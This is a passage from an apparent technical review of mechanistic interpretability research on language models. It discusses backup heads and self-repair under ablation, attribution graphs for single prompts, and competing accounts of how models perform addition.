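How much a circuit's uniqueness matters depends on what the circuit is used for. Any accurate circuit is enough for building a small program that imitates GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. A researcher who wants to stop the model from doing the task needs to know about every route that could produce the answer. Uniqueness matters most for claims about what the model does not do. Suppose someone uses a circuit to argue that the model chooses between the two names without using their gender. If a second circuit fit the evidence equally well and did use gender, the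 first circuit would not support that claim, however accurate it was.

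## Backup pathways and the idea of a default route

When researchers remove a circuit, the model sometimes still answers correctly because other components compensate. The removed circuit may still be the default route, meaning the path the model normally uses when undisturbed. To test whether it is, researchers have to distinguish the path that produced an answer from a backup that would have produced it if the first had failed.

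### Causes that an ablation can miss

Philosophers of causation have long discussed this problem. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. This is called pre-emption. If both stones hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the breaking is overdetermined. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but it does not follow that her throw did nothing. Similarly, an ablation tests whether a network's behavior would persist without a component, so a null result does not show that the component did nothing.

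An OR gate, which is on if at least one of its two inputs is on, shows this with numbers. Let p be 1 if the first component works and 0 if we ablate it, and let b do the same for the second. Two networks could produce these logit differences:

Pre-emption: 3p + 3(1 − p)b

Overdetermination: 3p + 3b, capped at 3

In the pre-emption network, the second component writes nothing as long as the first one works. In the overdetermined network, each component writes 3 whenever it can, and a later component limits the total. "Frozen" in the table means we hold a component's output at its value in the ordinary run.

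| Intervention | Pre-emption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate the first component | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate the second component | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate the first, with the second frozen | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate the second, with the first frozen | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two networks or, within the pre-emption network, the component that supplied the whole answer from the one that supplied nothing. Ablating one component while freezing the other at its ordinary output can do both. In the pre-emption network, the second component's ordinary output is 0, so ablating the first while the second is frozen removes the answer.

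Joseph Halpern's account of actual causality handles the bottle in the same way. Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) suggests using this framework to decide which component of a network is responsible for an output. The definition of a default route given earlier also holds facts fixed in this way. Path patching does too, by holding the other heads fixed, which is why it picked out the three name movers in the IOI circuit even though ablating them barely changed the logit difference.

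### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small developed backup name movers because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the amount it directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer (its direct effect) with the amount that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

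Ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

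The two changes have different implications for the default route, as two toy cases from the same paper show. Suppose an early component writes 2. With self-repair, a later component normally writes 0 but writes 2 when we ablate the early one, so the total is 2 both times. With erasure, the later component always cancels what the early one writes, so the total is 2 − 2 = 0 before the ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after it. The ablation leaves the total unchanged in both cases, but only self-repair involves a second way of producing the answer.

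Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

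Part of the self-repair came from normalisation. Ablating a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation divides by the stream's size, so whatever remains has a larger effect on the logits. On average this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough. Some of the rest came from a few MLP neurons that normally erase part of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both changes and lowers the logit by only 0.3. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, and no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

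Rushing and Nanda also questioned the distinction between name movers and backups. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. When given the residual stream that the name movers read, they began copying names on IOI prompts too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one to detect that it is needed does it and signals that it is done. They call this view speculative, and some heads, such as previous token heads and induction heads, do not seem to have replacements.

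### Removing a circuit to find its backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use self-repair as a search method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They point out that a perfect backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing. In the pre-emption network, the second component's term is multiplied by (1 − p), which is 0 while the first component works, so ablating the second component has no effect and its gradient is 0. The same is true of an irrelevant component, so a score based on such measurements in the intact model can't distinguish the two. Once the first component is removed, ablating the backup lowers the output from 3 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

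The method therefore ablates every candidate twice. If S is the set of components already removed and u is a candidate, its score is

E(effect of ablating u after removing S) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

where E measures the size of the change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. The subtraction matters because a component that is important in both conditions isn't a backup.

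Gong and colleagues tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small. They removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads to see whether the eight backup heads listed by Wang and colleagues ranked highest. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
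| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (the proposed score) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the effect, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

Freezing the normalisation improved the ranking, so the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described can't be what identifies the backups. The result also depended on which three heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing those sets instead of the name movers gave an average of 0.40.

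The agreement with the list is weaker evidence than it appears, because researchers had identified the backups in much the same way. A simple measure similar to the original method, which tracks how much each head's direct effect on the two names grew after the removal, reached 0.971. Gong and colleagues also ran a more independent test of whether the selected heads compensate for the removal. They removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight listed backups and 0.27 for random heads. The list of backups may therefore be incomplete.

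Another test gave a weaker result. Gong and colleagues removed the selected heads along with the name movers and compared the damage with that from removing the listed backups. The logit difference was off by 0.99 for the selected heads, not much better than the 1.24 for random ones, but the selected heads came considerably closer on the full output distribution.

The measurements also show that the eight backup heads were already helping, rather than dormant, before the name movers were removed. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. IOI is therefore a mixture of pre-emption and overdetermination.

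Beyond this circuit, the evidence is weaker. The score predicted which heads did the repair in 11 of 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit for continuing repeated patterns better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next-best induction heads, which are a harder control. A researcher must also specify which circuit to remove, so the backups the method finds depend on that choice.

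### Opposition that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that ablation activates anything. They argue that the components that appear to compensate respond to the ablated one in a fixed proportion, even in the undisturbed model. Most of those they found work against the signal, so when the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair.

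Testing this requires weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They identified one neuron in the Llama model and two in each of the others as the core. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

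They describe every intervention on the core as a dose, λ. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, and a dose of λ sets the neuron to 4 + 2λ. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's value. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is a dose of −2, so it pushes the neuron well past the value for the opposite verdict instead of just removing the signal. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but its dose varies between pairs of prompts.

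At each dose, the researchers measured how much some later part r of the network, usually a single neuron, contributed to the right verdict. Their claim is that for doses between −1 and 1

contribution of r = own + γλ

where "own" and the slope γ are constants for r. They call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. For one Mistral neuron, both "own" and γ are about −0.4. It therefore contributes −0.8 in the ordinary run, −0.4 when the core is neutral and about 0 when the core has the partner's value. At this last dose, the neuron has stopped opposing the verdict but does not yet support it.

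Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not be typical, because the researchers had selected parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted most of the variation at the two half doses, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fitted to the same three doses predicted better. The data therefore support a smooth response, but not specifically a straight line. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely a part's input weights matched what the core writes, and anyone can calculate that match without running the model.

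Even an exactly straight line could come from either a counterweight or a backup. Suppose a primary component writes 4 at full strength. In one network, a backup writes more as the primary weakens, and in another, a counterweight always subtracts three quarters of what the primary writes.

| Strength of the primary | Primary writes | Backup writes | Total with backup | Counterweight writes | Total with counterweight |
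|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The backup and the counterweight both have a slope of −3 and count as a self-repair of 3 by Rushing and Nanda's definition, since ablating a component that writes 4 lowers the total by only 1. But most of the answer remains after ablation with the backup, and none remains with the counterweight. They differ in what they write in the undisturbed model, which is 0 for the backup and −3 for the counterweight. A counterweight is part of the default route's normal operation, so a circuit that omits it will overstate how strongly the model prefers its answer.

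Ahmad and colleagues also reinterpret the IOI results. They varied the dose in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to head 10.7, the negative name mover that normally suppresses the right name. "Opposition" is the right word for this head, and the weakening of that opposition explains part of the apparent repair.

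The seven also include name mover 10.0 and four of the backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed. Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group add to the right answer's lead in the intact model, so a negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposes that answer. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that the backup heads respond to the name movers all the time, which counts against a mechanism that only damage triggers. But weaker opposition alone can't explain how the right answer survives. The logit difference is still 2.29 without the name movers, so something else must be promoting the right name.

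The two studies also give different estimates of how much the backups matter. In one, neutralising the two name movers raised the combined contribution of the four backup heads by about 0.25, based on their slopes. In the other, removing all three name movers raised the combined contribution of all eight backup heads by 1.11. Part of the gap may be due to the studies' different interventions and measures.

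### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours may have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". They measured this by subtracting the average logit of more than 400 nouns for inanimate things from that of more than 400 nouns for people. They then used the edge-scoring method EAP-IG to find a circuit in GPT-2 small and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

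A circuit that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour needed 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. A much smaller part of the circuit proved necessary, since faithfulness fell to between 0.014 and 0.056 when the researchers replaced the signals on the 20 highest-ranked edges with those from the opposite prompt. The other sets of 20 edges they tried this on, all drawn from the top 200, left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher.

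Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. The best circuit from this second search had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and even less in the other models. When they removed only the top 20 edges, the best result was still below 0.06. They conclude that their method can find no strong, compact backup. They leave open that a larger, more diffuse set of edges could take over, or that a different measure or dataset would reveal a backup.

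The second search adds less to the first result than it seems to. With the top 20 edges changed, the entire remaining model scored between 0.014 and 0.056, so there was almost nothing for a circuit search to find. The drop in score is more informative, because it shows that later components did not compensate even though nothing was frozen to prevent it.

This result may not generalise, for two reasons. First, one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, where the model begins to process the verb, so changing it may deprive every route of the information it needs. Second, the changed connections carried the opposite prompt's signal (a dose of −1), and a backup that responds when a signal is missing might not respond when the signal is present but wrong. Applying the same intervention to the name movers in IOI would show whether this test can detect a known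 backup.

### What "default" can mean

"The default route" could mean the path that a model uses most often, the path it uses when nobody intervenes, or the path that takes priority over others that could do the same job. A path can fit one of these meanings but not another. For example, a path may take priority over its alternatives on one prompt but be inactive on most others, and the path a model uses when nobody intervenes may have no alternatives.

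| Sense of "default" | What researchers have to measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most used | The share of ordinary inputs on which the path produces the answer | None of these experiments measures it |
| Used when undisturbed | Whether the answer depends on the path in the ordinary run | Path patching in IOI; the 20 edges in the animacy study; the core neurons in the true-or-false task |
| First in line | Whether other components take over once the path fails | The Hydra effect; the IOI backups found by ablation and conditional co-ablation |

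The default-route reading requires checking whether the middle sense holds for each input and counting the inputs for which it does. The share p in the definition covers that count. Being first in line, ahead of any backups, is an additional claim. The animacy circuit can be the default route without it, and having many backups doesn't make a circuit the default route. Experiments that find backups are still useful because they show when an ordinary ablation has underestimated a component's contribution.

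For IOI, the evidence supports a loose version of the first-in-line claim. On these prompts, the name movers contribute more than the backups, whose contribution grows when the name movers are ablated. But the backups also contribute when nothing is ablated, and Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on other text without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role on a class of prompts, relative to the components removed, and the head may have a different role on other text.

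### A backup is not a fallback branch

An algorithm can also contain an alternative path. For example, a program might look up a sum in a table and calculate it only if the table has no entry. Both branches run in normal use because the table covers only some inputs. A description that left out the calculation would be wrong about the rest, so an explanation read as an algorithm has to include it.

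If a backup acts only when a researcher damages the network, no input in the task domain makes it run. The algorithm reading covers the intermediate values that arise on those inputs, not states created by ablating the name movers, so a correct description of the algorithm can omit the backup. If the backup heads take over after an ablation, they carry out the same last step of the three-step IOI procedure, which is to output the remaining name, so their existence doesn't refute the procedure or add a condition to it.

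To establish a fallback branch, researchers would need to find ordinary prompts on which the name movers fail to copy the name and the backup heads copy it instead. They would also need to restore the name movers' signal on those prompts and check that the backup heads then do less. Backup heads copy names on other text, which makes such prompts worth looking for, but those heads may simply be the normal route there. A counterweight isn't a branch either, because it subtracts in proportion to the signal at every strength, and an algorithmic description would include that subtraction as an ordinary step.

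## Explanations of a single prompt, and arithmetic as a test case

Most of the circuits discussed so far describe average behavior over a set of prompts. An explanation built for a single prompt avoids the averaging, but it is also the clearest case of the instance reading, because no other prompt was used to find it. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts one at a time, and other methods do the same for any prompt a user might write. Addition is a good test of whether explanations of single prompts can together establish a procedure.

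### How an attribution graph is made

The best-known method comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model from 2024. Their graphs use "features" as nodes instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The features are units of a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature is inactive on most text and often responds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". It reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

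To explain why the model produced a particular token, the researchers take these steps:

1. They replace the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model.
2. They fit the replacement model to the prompt. They run the original model, copy its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and add error terms that make up the difference between the MLP blocks' real output and the transcoder's imitation.
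3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

   a(s) × w(s→t)

   where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it is active.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
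5. They group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.
6. They test the resulting hypotheses on the original model. Usually they set a group of features to the negative of its ordinary value and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Without the second step, the imitation is rough. On test prompts, the best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original only half the time. After the second step the two agree exactly, but the error terms would guarantee this however poor the transcoder was, and nobody can interpret what they contain. The agreement is therefore no evidence for the graph, and the evidence has to come from the interventions.

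For example, in the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is an interchange intervention on the intermediate value "the state", and its success is good evidence that the model used that value here. The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the state, so even one prompt can involve two routes.

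### What one graph supports

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic make modest claims for their graphs. They call their examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. Each published example captures a small fraction of what the model does.

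Some limits come from how the graph is made. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features at the option labelled B, but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though it can matter that one feature suppressed another.

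The replacement model may also compute the right values by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same changes inside both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Their interventions are also coarse. The researchers usually change several features at once, hold attention fixed, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

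Combining several graphs is hard because different prompts activate different features for what looks like the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for a question about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the graphs would therefore have understated how much the three computations share.

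A graph for one prompt can also make a feature look more general than it is. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained its own transcoder for GPT-2 small and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The top feature for the answer 18 promotes years after 12 and suppresses earlier ones, as a greater-than procedure should when the input is 11. Goodfire then ran the same sentence with about 100 different years. The feature's effect on the output did not clearly depend on the input year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature had an effect only for input years from 6 to 14.

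On the original prompt, "promote years after about 12" and "promote years after the one given" have nearly the same effect, just as the first-name rule and its rival give the same answer on ABBA prompts. Only prompts with other years distinguished them. The model may still compare years correctly by combining many features of this kind, but a description of that procedure would have to include features missing from the 1711 graph.

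### Query circuits

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, also explain single prompts, but they look for a circuit among the model's own heads and MLP blocks, so they need no replacement model. They first had to change the way researchers score a circuit. The usual faithfulness ratio divides by the gap between the model's performance on the prompt and on a corrupted version of it, and on a single prompt this gap can be tiny. They use

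1 − min(|(L(M) − L(C)) / (L(M) − L(M′))|, 1)

where L(M) is the model's performance on the prompt, L(M′) its performance on the corrupted prompt, and L(C) the circuit's performance on the original. On one exam question, these values were −0.04, −0.16 and 0.10. The usual ratio is above 2, which is hard to interpret. The new score is 0, because the circuit is further from the model than the corrupted run is.

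Estimates of each edge's importance are noisy when they come from a single prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez therefore generate paraphrases of the prompt, usually nine, build a circuit from each version, and keep the one that scores best on the original prompt.

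This helped a great deal on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, circuits with 1.3% of the edges reached an average score of 0.6. Circuits found using only the original prompt needed 51.7% of the edges to reach that level. Averaging the edge estimates over the paraphrases did no better than using the original prompt, so the gain comes from choosing among circuits.

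The reported score is hard to interpret because it was also used to choose the best of ten circuits. Picking the highest score raises the result even if the circuits differ only by luck, and adding paraphrases can never lower it. Wu and Barez compare the search to a lottery. To test whether the circuits were unrelated, they compared the ten circuits for one IOI prompt with the circuit for the whole dataset, each with 500 edges. All eleven shared 66 edges, whereas random selections of that size would almost certainly share none. The circuits are therefore related, though most of each circuit's edges are not common to all eleven.

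They also tested whether a higher score makes a circuit more useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun, they used each circuit to find gender-related features and then set those features to zero. This reduced the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she", initially 0.542, by 0.063 with the best circuit for each prompt and by 0.011 with the worst. The score is therefore informative, but even the features found with the best circuits accounted for only a small part of the bias.

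### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good case for moving from one prompt to many, because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues began with the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. The graph contains two main paths, which work in parallel:

| Path | From the numbers | Intermediate feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 36, about 60 | "Something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is about 92 |
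| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

Together the two results determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is closer to the right one than to any other. Here the estimate, 92, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The procedure needs no separate step for carrying a 1, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, which taught it nothing about its own method.

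Ameisen and colleagues call the intermediate features lookup tables, and they can explain why the model needs them. A feature adds its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Let f(a, b) be that total, measured from the threshold, when the two numbers are a and b. If the feature reads the numbers directly, f is one amount that depends on a plus another that depends on b, and therefore

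f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input must be positive for both. If each number adds its own contribution to that input, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of them must then be positive too, and the feature is wrongly active for that pair. A feature therefore can't detect a sum in one step. The model first has to detect particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, and then group those with the same result.

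The interventions' results mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit path but left the size path largely intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

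The researchers then examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked at the transcoder weights, which are the same for every prompt, between features active on at least ten of these sums. Most of the connections made sense. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers that end in 5. The pattern from 36 + 59 therefore recurs across the whole range. Running every sum also let the researchers correct some labels. They had used examples of ordinary text to label one feature as "sums that end in 5", but it was a feature for "6 plus 9".

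The lookup feature also works outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in tables of astronomical observations and in academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which a reader can calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction of the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

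This is much stronger evidence than a single graph, but it doesn't establish an algorithm. The fixed weights belong to the replacement model and exclude connections that pass through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams reproduce, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. It is therefore unclear how many of the 10,000 answers the two-path description alone would get right.

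### Many rules of thumb, or a set of circles

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already described arithmetic in language models as a collection of rules of thumb. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 100 to test it, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer there.

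Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of these blocks, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many respond to a simple pattern. On 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two operands falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder on division. No single neuron picks out the answer, 158, but many of them each raise its logit slightly. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

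Two figures support this account. The first is the circuit's faithfulness of 0.96, but that score is for a circuit with whole MLP blocks, so it does not test the rules of thumb. It is also based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, which can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Logits of 19 and 20, for example, give 0.95. The second figure is that 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one type of rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts the rule covers, so a label can be wrong for many of those prompts. Nanda and colleagues met a stricter standard in their small network, where they replaced neurons with formulas and the accuracy did not change.

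Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead proposed a trigonometric procedure, starting from how a model represents numbers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, they found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, and keeping only these subspaces preserved much of the model's performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as a version of the clock procedure known from modular addition, with a separate calculation for each modulus.

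The circles and the two paths are less different than they sound. Suppose a model scores each candidate answer to 36 + 59 as the clock does, by the cosine of its angle from 95 on each circle, and weights the circles equally:

| Candidate | Modulo 100 | Modulo 10 | Modulo 5 | Modulo 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 0.809 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.81 |

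The three smaller circles separate 95 from 94 but not from 85, so they serve the same function as the last-digit path. The circle of 100 barely separates 95 from 94 but does separate it from 85, as the size path does. Since 195 also scores 4, the circles can't separate it from 95, and the model also needs the part of its representation that tracks size directly.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the three accounts similarly. They describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method, and say that some resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted with waves. They also found the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues had described, but connected in stages, which they call a "graph of heuristics". The accounts conflict in places. Some important features respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 950 to 959, and no small set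 of waves describes these features well. Nikankin and colleagues likewise regard periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their less important features may be artefacts of the transcoder dividing up a periodic representation badly.

One of the three teams made this comparison, and the teams did not all study the same models. The comparison shows that the accounts are largely compatible, but it does not establish that any of them is complete.

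### When a set of rules counts as an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast rules of thumb with algorithms, but a set of rules can be written as a program. Let each rule j have a condition on the prompt, a set of answers A(j) and a weight w(j). The score of a candidate answer c is

the sum of w(j) over all rules j whose condition holds and whose set A(j) contains c

and the program outputs the candidate with the highest score. Suppose one rule for 226 − 68 favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Someone could re-implement this from the description, and its intermediate values are the conditions that hold. Nothing in the definition of the algorithm reading excludes such a procedure for being long or inelegant.

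But the same format can describe any behaviour. If we allow the condition "the prompt is 226 − 68" with the set {158}, we can write one rule per prompt and reproduce every answer the model gives, including its mistakes. We could write such a table for a model that adds, one that computes quus, or one that gives arbitrary but consistent answers. The table only restates the model's answers, so calling it the model's algorithm would add nothing.

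A set of rules is informative if it is much shorter than the table and still correct on sums that weren't used to write it. The last-digit rules do well by this measure, since only 100 pairs of digits determine the last digit of all 10,000 sums. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled can't be a plain table either, because there are only 3,200 important neurons for 501,501 possible additions within the limits they set for Llama3-8B, where neither the numbers nor the result exceed 1,000. The rules also have to be the ones the model uses, so changing the value of one condition inside the network should change the answer as the rules predict. The swap from 1995 to 1998 is a test of this kind.

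The answer also depends on the task domain. The school method works for numbers of any length. A set of rules about ranges up to 1,000 could be exactly what a model uses for sums within that range and still fail on longer numbers. The rules would then be an algorithm for that limited task, not for addition in general. "Neither robust algorithms nor memorization" fairly describes such a model if "robust" means working beyond the range on which the rules were learned.

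### Dividing up the weights

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so an explanation based on them might avoid piecing together explanations of single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with their transcoders on ordinary text and found the fixed weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection that never has any effect because they are never active together. They removed many of these spurious connections by accounting for how often features are active together, but the explanation then depends again on the text used to measure this.

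Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the original model's weights instead of training a replacement for its MLP blocks. They write each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a subcomponent that detects one direction in its input (V) and writes one direction in its output (U). Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. There are countless ways to split a matrix like this, so the researchers look for one in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible at each token. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs.

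Their test of "not needed" is stricter than an ordinary ablation of everything outside a circuit. The output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is weakened or removed, and the training method searches for the most damaging combination. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary circuit could omit them. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so both count as needed under the stricter rule. The rule still leaves some ambiguity. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the answer, marking either one as needed and the other as unneeded passes the test.

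The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, about 10,000 had any effect, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Many had roles that people could describe. Subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. The researchers could explain some attention patterns, which attribution graphs leave out, by pairing a subcomponent of the queries with one of the keys. They also edited subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

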